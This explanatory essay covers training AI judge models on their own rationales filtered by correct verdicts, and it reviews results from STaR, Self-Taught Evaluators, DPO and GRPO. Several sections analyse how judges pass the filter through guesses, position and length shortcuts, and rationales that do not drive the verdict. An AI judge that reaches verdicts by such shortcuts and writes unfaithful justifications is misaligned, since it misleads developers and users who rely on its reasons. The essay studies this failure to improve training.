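# Training AI judges on their own rationales, filtered by correct verdicts

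## What is a judge's rationale, and who writes it?

A judge is a language model that reads answers and gives a verdict, usually on which of two answers is better and sometimes on whether a single answer is correct. Most judges write a rationale before the verdict, which should give the reasons for it. Papers also call this text a "critique", "judgment" or "reasoning trace". Developers train judges partly by having a model imitate good rationales. Reading every candidate rationale is slow and expensive, so a common shortcut is to keep the ones that end in a correct verdict.

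A judge can reach the right verdict for good or bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A offers sympathy, then three bulleted suggestions. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety is a physiological response involving the amygdala, and advises more practice. One rationale picks A because it acknowledges the user's feelings, while B is clinical and insensitive. Another picks A because its bulleted list is easier to scan than B's dense paragraph. Both verdicts match the label, which is the verdict that the data records as right.

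The second rationale contains no obvious falsehood, since A does have bullets and B is a single paragraph. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) separate three ways a rationale can fail: it can make false claims about the answers, overlook the issues that matter, or make claims that don't support the verdict. A sound rationale avoids all three. The bullet-list rationale overlooks the issues that matter, and a judge that relied on it would presumably pick the wrong answer when the colder one had the bullets.

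That pair is an illustration, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from real judges. A user wanted short ads for something named Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose answer B, as did the human experts. o3 found that A's ads broke the limit and never named the product, and it acknowledged that B had dropped the "in advance" idea. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clear labelling of each option and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but it did not check their length. o3's rationale contained three of the experts' four reasons, and o3-mini's contained none.

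### What judges are used for

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, critics, verifiers and reward models among the roles a judge can fill. Depending on the role, the verdict can be a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Research on training judges deals mostly with the last kind.

Developers use judges to pick the best of several candidate answers and to stand in for human raters on benchmarks. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that many popular leaderboards depend on one fixed judge such as GPT-4. The other main use is in training another model, the policy, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. A judge used this way is called a generative reward model.

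The older tool for that job is a reward model that outputs only a number. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A developer copies a language model, replaces its last layer with one that produces a single score r, and trains it on pairs of answers where people chose one over the other. The model's probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give 0.5 and a large gap gives a value near 0 or 1. Training widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers.

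Such a score is hard to question. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports one reward model's scores for three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing one word, "superposition" to "entanglement", scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong copy scored 4.66. The extra length seems to have raised the score, but the three numbers alone can't confirm that. A judge's rationale at least gives readers reasons they can check.

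Writing a rationale first can also make the verdict more accurate. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, not trained as a judge, on pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Taking the majority of 32 samples, the model matched the dataset's label 52.25% of the time when it answered at once and 67.75% when it reasoned first. But writing takes more compute, since a number-only model uses about as much as generating one token (a word or piece of a word), while a judge may write hundreds. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at more than a hundredfold per verdict. Its writing judges beat its best number-only models by between one and two points on two standard tests, but the two kinds started from different base models, so writing may not explain the whole difference.

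### Where rationales come from

People are the obvious source of rationales, but they have written few. A typical preference dataset holds prompts, two answers to each, and a record of which answer won. Anthropic's early and much-used HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 such pairs. Only in October 2024 did Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) release, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, what was to their knowledge the first open general-purpose dataset with reasons written by humans. It had 7,118 pairs. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476. Three to five annotators judged each of those pairs and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words, and the project took over 6,400 annotators. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most datasets still held only labels in January 2026, and attributes this to the cost and difficulty of getting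 good critiques. Annotations also become outdated, because they concern the answers of models that newer models soon outperform.

Human reasons are not necessarily good training text either. They are short and tend to give a conclusion without the checks behind it. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, which compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, the reason given is only that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", plus a remark about additional facts. That reason is sound for this pair, because the guidelines rank formatting below following instructions and correctness, and both answers had passed on those. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on these written reasons, it scored 88.1 on a standard test, against 90.0 for the same model trained on the labels alone. They warn that the dataset was small and the reasons free-form,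 so other data could reverse the result.

A developer usually has plenty of labels but few written rationales, so a model writes the missing ones. The judge itself can write several rationales for each pair, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label, a step called verdict filtering. The developer can also show a model the label first and ask for a rationale that leads to it, called a hinted rationale. A third option is to take rationales from a stronger model, usually with the same filter on the verdict.

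All of these depend on the label. Some labels come from people, who disagree often enough that accuracy on some older datasets tops out between 60% and 70%, as Lambert and colleagues note. Others come from a known correct answer, as in mathematics, or from how someone built the pair. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, for instance, a model answers the user's request, then writes a slightly different request and answers that one well. The second answer is a poor reply to the original request, so the first counts as the winner and nobody has to annotate the pair.

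### How a judge learns from them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example text. The developer shows the model a prompt with two answers and adjusts it to make each token of the text that follows, a rationale and verdict, more probable. The objective that Mahan and colleagues use covers both the rationale and the verdict. Since the rationale may be hundreds of tokens long and the verdict only one or a few, nearly all of what the model learns to imitate is rationale, even though the developer filtered the examples only by verdict.

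Imitation throws away the failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses them. It takes two texts written for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. To train a judge this way, the developer pairs a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same two answers. (The word "pair" does double duty in this literature: a pair of answers to judge, and a pair of rationales to learn from.)

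In reinforcement learning on verdicts, the judge learns from fresh batches of its own rationales instead of a fixed collection of texts. Each rationale earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training updates the judge before it writes the next batch. Suppose the judge writes eight rationales for one pair and six reach the right verdict. In the widely used variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.75, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each of the six then gets a score of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73, and every token in a rationale gets that rationale's score. In the example of the failed presentation, the rationale about empathy and the one about bullets would both get +0.58. According to Wang and colleagues' paper on natural language feedback, this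 kind of reinforcement learning had become the mainstream way to train generative reward models by January 2026.

Filtering rationales, building DPO pairs and giving rewards can all be called outcome-only training when the training signal depends only on the verdict.

### From solving problems to judging answers

Verdict filtering descends from a method for teaching models to solve problems. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a dataset of questions with known answers and only a handful of worked examples, ten or so. Their loop goes like this:

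1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the rationales whose answer is correct.
3. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.
4. Generate new rationales with the improved model and repeat until performance stops rising.

Step 3 starts from the original model each time to avoid overfitting. For questions the model got wrong, the full method also provides the correct answer as a hint.

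On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. On sums of up to five digits it scored 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained on answers without rationales. The paper acknowledges that the filter assumes rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't. This seems fairly safe for long addition, because a model is unlikely to guess a five-digit sum. It seems less safe for CommonsenseQA, where a guess among five options is right one time in five, and less safe still for a judge choosing between two answers, where a guess is right half the time.

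Researchers began applying the loop to judging in 2024. That August, in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues used it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and response pairs with constructed labels. They sampled 15 rationales per pair, kept one at random from those that reached the correct verdict, and dropped the pair if none did. In October, Mahan and colleagues did much the same with an 8-billion-parameter model and existing preference data, and tried both supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the results.

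Researchers measure judges like these on a few shared tests:

- RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The best models had passed 95% by 2025. Its successor, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, is harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it.
- RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one from the same model for most of its prompts, and presents both in three styles from terse to heavily formatted. Its hard subset contains the comparisons where the wrong answer has the fancier style.
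- JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where the label depends on objective correctness. Judges see each pair in both orders, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Many papers report position-consistent accuracy on it, the share of pairs a judge gets right both ways round. Independent coin flips would score 25%.
- HelpSteer3 is the preference dataset with written reasons. Researchers use one part for training and hold out another for testing.

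The accuracy figures from all four depend only on the verdict, as the training signal does, and only HelpSteer3 includes human reasons to compare a rationale with. So when a judge trains on its own filtered rationales and its accuracy goes up, the score doesn't show whether it has become better at working out which answer is better and why, or at picking winners by whatever cues work and writing a plausible paragraph before the verdict.

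## What does filtering by verdict select for?

A judge trained on filtered rationales imitates the ones that pass the filter. Which ones pass depends on how often each kind of rationale reaches the labelled verdict, and we can work out much of this with basic probability.

### The procedure

In the version that Wang and colleagues used for their self-taught evaluator, one round goes like this:

1. Take a labelled pair of answers, put the two in random order, and have the current judge write N rationales, each ending in a verdict. (N was 15.)
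2. Read the verdict off the end of each text.
3. Delete every rationale whose verdict differs from the label. If none is left, delete the pair.
4. Pick one survivor at random.
5. Draw equal numbers of examples labelled "A is better" and "B is better".
6. Fine-tune the seed model, the one that training started from, on the result.
7. Have the new judge write a fresh set of rationales, and start again.

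At no point does anyone, human or model, check what a rationale claims.

Step 5 stops the judge from gaining by always giving the same verdict. If three quarters of the labels were A, a judge that always answered A would have three quarters of its rationales kept. Such imbalances are easy to miss. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, describes one in an earlier build of its own data. The prompt templates rotated in step with the alternation between right and wrong answers, which left two templates with a 75/25 split of labels, and the data still passed every check then in place.

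Restarting from the seed model in step 6 preserves the previous round's progress because the new rationales already reflect it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used the same loop on models that solve mathematics and coding problems. Restarting worked about as well on the trained task as continuing from the last round's model, and much better on tasks outside the training set.

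Developers differ over which pairs to delete. Most recipes drop a pair that the judge never gets right, because it yields no correct rationale to train on. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek's judge, also dropped examples that the model got right every time, as too easy. GRPO does both automatically, because it gives every rationale for a pair a score of zero when they all earn the same reward. Dropping easy pairs saves compute but shifts the training set towards pairs where the judge is less certain.

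Getting 15 different rationales for one pair requires some randomness in the sampling, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Zelikman and colleagues mostly took a single, highly probable rationale per question. When they tried higher temperatures to get more training data, more rationales reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On arithmetic, the written working became meaningless. Judge training usually relies on random sampling anyway. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, drew 40 rationales per pair at a temperature of 0.8, higher than the settings that had caused these problems for Zelikman and colleagues.

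### Which rationales survive

Write x for a request with its two answers, r for a rationale, v for the verdict and v* for the label. The judge writes r with probability p(r|x), and then a verdict that matches the label with probability p(v*|r,x). Averaged over all the rationales it might write, its chance of matching the label is p(v*|x). By Bayes' rule, the survivors follow the distribution

q(r|x) = p(r|x) · p(v*|r,x) / p(v*|x)

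Filtering multiplies a rationale's frequency by its chance of reaching the label, divided by the judge's average chance. If one rationale is twice as likely as another to end in the right verdict, its share doubles relative to the other's. Nothing else about the text enters the formula. In the example of the failed presentation, the rationale about empathy and the one about bullets both lead to answer A almost every time. If the judge wrote the bullet version three times as often as the empathy version before filtering, it will also be three times as common among the rationales that remain.

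Singh and colleagues derive this formula as one of the two steps of expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm. Sampling and filtering carry out the first step, which reweights a model's outputs by their chance of success. Fine-tuning carries out the second, which trains the model to match the reweighted distribution. If both steps were exact, the judge's overall likelihood of reaching the training labels would never fall from one round to the next, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the rationales.

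Filtering is also close to reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues show. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ 1(v = v*) · ∇ log p(r,v|x) ]

In words, this means sampling a rationale and a verdict, and making the whole text more probable if the verdict is right. The term 1(v = v*) is zero for wrong verdicts, so those samples drop out, as they do in the filter. Fine-tuning on the samples that pass the filter approximates this but takes many steps on one batch before sampling again.

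Keeping one surviving rationale per pair changes how much each pair counts, though. In the gradient above, a pair that the judge gets right 10% of the time counts for less than one it gets right 90% of the time. With one survivor each, the two count equally, which amounts to following the gradient of log p(v*|x) instead of p(v*|x). This gives more influence to hard pairs, whose surviving rationales are the least trustworthy.

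Sun and colleagues use an equation to show a limitation of outcome-only training. A judge's expected reward equals its probability of giving the correct verdict. The rationale is not a term in the equation, so two judges that are right equally often get the same expected reward, even if one writes sound rationales and the other writes nonsense.

### Guessing

How much the filter helps depends on how often unsound rationales reach the right verdict. Suppose that 60% of a judge's rationales are sound, and that 95% of those end in the right verdict (the other 5% are slips and close calls). The remaining 40% are unsound and amount to guesses that are right half the time. Out of 100 rationales, 57 sound ones and 20 unsound ones pass the filter, so the unsound share falls from 40% to 26%.

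Suppose the same model, with the same mix of reasoning, instead answers an open-ended question that a guess would get right 1% of the time. Now 57 sound rationales and 0.4 unsound ones pass the filter, so the unsound share falls to 0.7%. The filter is far more selective only because the question has more possible wrong answers.

The filter leaves a larger share of unsound rationales on hard pairs. If only 10 of 100 rationales are sound, it keeps an average of 9.5 of those and 45 of the 90 unsound ones, so 83% of the survivors are unsound. This matters because the judge presumably has the most to learn from hard pairs.

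Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to decide whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. They note that asking a model to check each solution step by step, and keeping only the checks that end in the right yes or no, often still leaves poor rationales, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. They therefore gave the model a reference solution to work from. Zelikman and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and called filtering them out an open problem. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on natural language feedback, make the same complaint about reinforcement learning on verdicts, where lucky guesses earn the full reward and add noise to the training signal.

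### More samples and wrong labels

When there are only two possible verdicts, deleting the pairs for which no rationale reaches the label removes hardly any of the pairs that the judge doesn't understand. Fifteen random guesses would include at least one correct verdict 99.997% of the time, whereas fifteen guesses at an open-ended answer, each with a 1% chance of being right, would include a correct one only 14% of the time. The recipe of Saha and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their judge writes evaluation plans without seeing the answers, then carries out each plan eight times. Even if a plan had no bearing on the request and the judge guessed every verdict, at least one of the eight would be correct 99.6% of the time.

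Drawing more samples per pair can cancel the filter's effect. Suppose the judge always reasons soundly on 60% of the pairs and always guesses on the other 40%. With one sample per pair, the filter removes half of the guessed pairs, and the unsound share falls to 26%, as before. With fifteen samples per pair and one rationale with a correct verdict kept, almost every guessed pair contributes a lucky guess, and the unsound share returns to 40%. Real judges probably fall between this case and the one where sound and unsound rationales mix within each pair, since some pairs are harder than others but few are hopeless. Requiring at least 12 of the 15 verdicts to match the label would remove most of the guessed pairs, because coin flips match that often less than 2% of the time, but it would also remove many hard pairs that the judge sometimes reasons about well.

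Some of the labels may be wrong, since Wang and colleagues describe the losing answer in their constructed pairs as only "likely" to be worse. When a label is wrong, the filter deletes most sound rationales because they usually favour the other answer. If 60 of 100 rationales for mislabelled pairs are sound, 3 sound and 20 unsound ones survive, so 87% of the survivors are unsound. Many of these will contain false or irrelevant claims in favour of the worse answer, because most true and relevant claims favour the better one.

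Sampling more rationales per pair also makes this worse. One sample matches a wrong label 23% of the time, so most mislabelled pairs would drop out. With fifteen samples, at least one matches 98% of the time, so nearly all the mislabelled pairs stay in. If the filter keeps one rationale per pair and a little under a quarter of the labels are wrong, the rationales it keeps are no sounder than unfiltered ones.

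That error rate is plausible, given how often people disagree about the labels in older preference datasets, although a disputed label isn't always wrong. Mistakes in building the pairs can do more damage. An early build of *JudgeSense* reused the same answers in several pairs and gave them contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

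### Why repetition might help

Across many pairs, the filter can still favor more reliable reasoning. Counting bullets leads to the right verdict on the pair about the failed presentation, so the filter keeps that rationale. On a pair where the colder answer has the bullets, the same habit leads to the wrong verdict, and the filter deletes the rationale. If a type of reasoning recurs across examples and its accuracy holds steady, a type that is right more often will on average make up a larger share of the rationales that are kept, even though no one reads them.

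Each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound rationales by the ratio of their accuracies. If sound rationales lead to the correct verdict 95% of the time and guesses do so 50% of the time, the ratio of sound to unsound rationales grows 1.9-fold per round. The table gives the unsound share after repeated rounds, assuming that each new judge produces sound and unsound rationales in exactly the same proportions as the filtered set it was trained on.

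| Starting mix | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sound, the rest guesses | 40% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% sound, the rest guesses | 90% | 83% | 71% | 57% | 27% |
| 60% sound, the rest a shortcut that is right 90% of the time | 40% | 39% | 37% | 36% | 34% |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the optimistic case that applies to GRPO. The paper calls reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of samples with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large enough group of samples, correct reasoning gets an average score of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, and incorrect reasoning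 gets −p(α − β)/σ. As long as α is greater than β, the score is positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

With the numbers from the first example, sound rationales score +0.43 on average and unsound ones −0.64. But an unsound rationale that reaches the right verdict still scores +0.55, the same as a sound one that does. The method penalizes unsound rationales only when they reach the wrong verdict, so it relies on enough of them doing so.

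Wen and colleagues support the theorem with training runs on mathematics, in which a second model checked the reasoning. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps of training and kept rising. But after 180 steps, when nearly all the answers to the easier training questions were right, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning, even though lucky guesses should be rare in mathematics.

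### Shortcuts that usually work

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the optimistic case. The filter barely selects against a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, raising the odds of soundness by only 6% per round. The theorem's α − β has shrunk from 0.45 to 0.05.

The same shortcut does very well against guessing. Suppose a judge starts with 10% sound rationales, 10% that rely on the shortcut, and 80% guesses. After five rounds, 48% are sound, 37% rely on the shortcut, and 15% are guesses. The judge's accuracy has risen from 58.5% to 86%, but more than half of its rationales are still unsound. So a large gain in accuracy is compatible with both accounts of what the judge has learned, and the first few rounds would look much the same under either.

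The theorem holds for any property of a rationale that goes along with right answers, not just soundness. Wen and colleagues swap "correct" and "incorrect" for "long" and "short" to explain why a model's reasoning tends to get longer during training. They also accept that α may not exceed β, since a bias from pre-training might happen to give the right answer, and training would then reinforce it. For a judge, the obvious risk is a cue that comes from how the pairs were built. In the self-taught evaluator's constructed pairs, for instance, a judge could do well by spotting the answer that fits a different request, without checking any facts.

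These calculations rest on several idealized assumptions. Real rationales don't all divide into sound and unsound, since a single one may contain a good reason and two bad ones. Fine-tuning on one surviving rationale per pair won't exactly reproduce the survivors' mix of sound and unsound reasoning. Accuracy could also rise or fall from round to round. The optimistic case gets stronger if sound reasoning becomes more reliable with practice, and weaker if the judge finds better shortcuts.

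The assumption that seems to me most doubtful is that the verdict depends on the rationale at all.

If a judge settles on its verdict from the pair alone and then writes a rationale, p(v*|r,x) is the same for every rationale, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the rationales that pass the filter are no different from the rest. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems from 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only its final answer, and measured how much that answer changed when they cut its reasoning short. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the model's answer became less dependent on its reasoning. On 17, it became harder for another model to recover a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Only the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points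 reliably improved on both measures. Judges might behave differently, but Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, so there is no obvious reason to expect a judge choosing between two verdicts to do better.

### Asking in both orders

Choosing by position is one shortcut that developers can prevent. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all limited to about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. Zarei and colleagues interpret this to mean that judges fall back on position when they can't tell the summaries apart.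 If so, many of the "guesses" in the examples above are choices by position. With balanced labels, those choices are also right half the time, so the arithmetic doesn't change.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter reward, given only when the judge reaches the correct verdict in both orders of the two answers. A judge that always picks the first answer never earns it, and a judge that flips coins earns it a quarter of the time. If errors in sound rationales are independent across the two orders, they lead to the reward 90% of the time. In the example with 60% sound rationales, the unsound share of rewarded rationales would then fall to 16% instead of 26%.

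Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on both orders of every pair, with and without the stricter reward, and tested it on pairs whose labels come from objectively correct answers. The stricter reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9% and cut the share of verdicts that flipped from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58% to 59%. By subtraction, the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%. So some of the verdicts that stopped flipping became right in both orders and others became wrong in both, as one would expect if the judge had become more consistent without getting much better at telling which answer was correct.

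A preference for length passes this test because swapping the answers doesn't change which is longer. A length rule that is right on 90% of pairs in one order is right on the same 90% in both. Sound rationales whose mistakes are independent between the two orders also lead to the correct verdict in both on about 90% of pairs, so the stricter reward would remove their small advantage over the length rule.

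Few datasets would favor longer responses that strongly, but human verdicts do tend to favor them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that humans chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and that twelve judges chose it in 64.9% on average. Always picking the longer response would therefore have matched the human verdict about 60% of the time. Under an ordinary verdict filter, the ratio of rationales that follow this rule to rationales that flip a coin would grow 1.2-fold per round. If the filter required a correct verdict in both orders, the ratio would grow 2.4-fold, because the rule gives the same verdict in either order, while coin flips would fail three times out of four.

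Longer answers are often better, so these percentages alone don't prove a bias. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs when Zarei and colleagues left length uncontrolled, and 57% after they equalized the lengths. Some of that difference might reflect extra useful content in the longer summaries. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with two tests. The first compares an answer with an expanded version that is longer but no better, and the second compares a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of the five judges preferred the expanded version in the first test, even though they could recognize a more complete answer, picking it 88% to 100% of the time in the second.

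A developer using a verdict filter could address this by training on enough pairs where the padded answer loses. The accuracy of always picking the longer answer would then fall towards that of a coin flip, and the filter could remove that rule at something like the 1.9-fold rate. This only works for shortcuts the developer already knows about.

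## Does filtering by verdict make judges more accurate?

The results are mixed. In August 2024, one experiment with verdict filtering reported a 13-point gain on RewardBench. Two months later, another found no gain on its main dataset. In most comparisons since then, judges have improved more when training also used the rationales that the filter throws away.

### A large gain on constructed pairs

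The 13 points came from Wang and colleagues' self-taught evaluator, which started as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They had another model, Mixtral, sort a large pool of real users' requests by type, and kept the 20,582 it classed as reasoning. Mixtral also wrote both answers to each request. Training then ran for five rounds.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The HelpSteer2 labels here come from human ratings, and MT-Bench is a set of chat questions with human verdicts.

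| Test | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| – Chat | 97.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| – Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| – Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| – Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2, average of both orders | 65.5 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2, position-consistent | 56.5 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
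| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Two thirds of the RewardBench gain came in the first round, which used rationales written by Mixtral. The judge began training on its own rationales in round 2, so self-training added 4.4 points. Mixtral's rationales may not have been essential, though, because one round reached 83.5 in a side experiment where Llama-3-70B generated the synthetic data. The later rounds brought small gains, and the differences among the last three could be noise, since a score near 88% on 2,985 prompts has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

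Although all the training requests were meant to involve reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category rose by only 2.5 points, while Chat Hard rose by 25 and Safety by 22. Chat Hard takes many of its pairs from a test called LLMBar, in which the losing answer often responds to a related but different instruction. Wang and colleagues built their losing answers the same way, so their training may have prepared the judge for this category in particular. The resemblance can't fully explain the gain, because training on coding requests from the same pool lowered Chat Hard accuracy slightly, to 55.9.

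The rise in Safety is even odder, because the score went from 69.2 to 79.4 when Wang and colleagues trained the judge only on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Those problems probably taught it little about safety. More likely, the untrained model was handling safety comparisons badly for some general reason, and almost any practice at judging helped. The untrained model's successor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 82.2 on RewardBench with no judge training, an improvement about half as large as the gain from the five rounds of training.

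Judges may have had little room to improve on their MT-Bench scores. GPT-4 scored 79.1 on it, and human experts agree with each other only about 80% of the time on such comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same procedure on human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer2. After four rounds, the judge trained on these pairs scored 87.0, and the one trained on constructed pairs scored 87.7. The human-label judge did better on Reasoning (85.1 against 82.2) and worse on Chat Hard (77.2 against 80.3). A reward model built from Llama-3-70B and trained on HelpSteer2, which outputs a score without a rationale, reached 88.8. The self-taught evaluator roughly matched it without using human labels, which was the purpose of the project.

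### No gain on UltraFeedback

Mahan and colleagues tried a similar loop on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They sampled only once per pair, used a different third of the data in each of three rounds, and continued training the latest model instead of going back to the original.

Fine-tuning on the filtered rationales didn't improve accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The fine-tuned model scored 67.4% and the untrained model 67.75%, both by majority vote over 32 samples. Models trained on the same labels without rationales reached 73% to 74%, whether they output a number or just a verdict. Further rounds of filtering and fine-tuning didn't help either. With a single sample per test pair, the judge scored 67.4% after the first round, 67.1% after the second and 66.1% after the third.

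Mahan and colleagues then used the rejected rationales as negatives in DPO. Accuracy rose to 73.9% with 32 votes, matching the models that had no rationales. With a single sample, accuracy improved in every round, from 69.3% to 71.7% to 72.1%.

The DPO judge also did best on RewardBench, which none of these models had been trained for. With 32 votes it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the model trained to give only a verdict and about 77% for the one trained on filtered rationales. The paper gives two 32-vote scores for the untrained model, 75.2% and 77.8%. So fine-tuning on filtered rationales either raised the score by about two points or lowered it by about one, while DPO raised it by at least four.

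One of the researchers' examples shows the kind of mistake that DPO can correct. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge assesses criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and picks B for being more detailed. The DPO judge's rationale also criticizes A's lack of depth, but it picks A because the user asked for two species and B names three. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the judge's reasons improved.

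Filtered fine-tuning did raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the other dataset, UltraInteract, from 68.8% to 80.1%, again with 32 votes. UltraInteract covers mathematics, coding and logic. DPO reached 90.2% on it, and the number-only models about 94%.

On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the DPO judge scored 87.2%, up from 76.6% for the untrained model. The verdict-only model fell to 70.8%, and a standard number-only reward model did worse than chance. On the other categories, the DPO judge scored 75.0%, down from 78.0% for the untrained model. The judge trained on filtered rationales had become better at judging UltraInteract pairs but somewhat worse at judging other things. It scored 72.0% on RewardBench as a whole, below the untrained model's scores on both the reasoning questions and the other categories.

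### Why the results differ

The two recipes differ in so many ways that nobody can be certain which difference mattered, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Label quality is probably one factor. Filtering works badly when labels are wrong, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and Liu and colleagues relabelled part of UltraFeedback because of quality issues when they used it to train DeepSeek's judge. Filtering worked on UltraInteract, which mostly contrasts correct with incorrect solutions, and on the self-taught evaluator's constructed pairs, which also have a fairly clear winner. However, the UltraFeedback labels can't have been useless, because judges trained on them with the other methods gained six points.

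Model size seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues tested only a 70-billion-parameter judge and list this as a limitation. Whitehouse and colleagues provide better evidence, reporting results for Saha and colleagues' judges at two sizes. Both judges were trained on about 22,000 constructed pairs with two rounds of DPO. PPE Correctness, in the table below, is a set of answer pairs from benchmarks where the right answer can be checked. Random guessing scores 50% on it and 25% on JudgeBench.

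| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| 8B, after DPO | 83.0 | 53.0 | 30.2 |
| 70B, untrained | 85.4 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| 70B, after DPO | 93.8 | 70.2 | 56.6 |

The small judge gained 13.5 points on RewardBench and got slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The large judge improved at both. We would expect this if training on verdicts mainly amplifies reasoning the model can already do, since an 8B model that is barely above chance on a type of question produces few sound rationales to select from. A gain on RewardBench alone is therefore weak evidence that a small judge has improved in general.

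Model size doesn't explain everything, since Mahan and colleagues gained 11 points from filtering with an 8B model on UltraInteract. The number of samples may also have contributed, since the self-taught evaluator's fifteen samples per pair would have brought in more of the hard pairs than a single sample does. Neither paper varied that number.

### What the rejected rationales add

There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from a judge imitating its own text. Suppose that it trains on everything it writes about a pair x, with no filter. The expected first update is zero:

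E[ ∇ log p(r,v|x) ] = Σ p(r,v|x) · ∇p(r,v|x) / p(r,v|x) = ∇ Σ p(r,v|x) = ∇1 = 0

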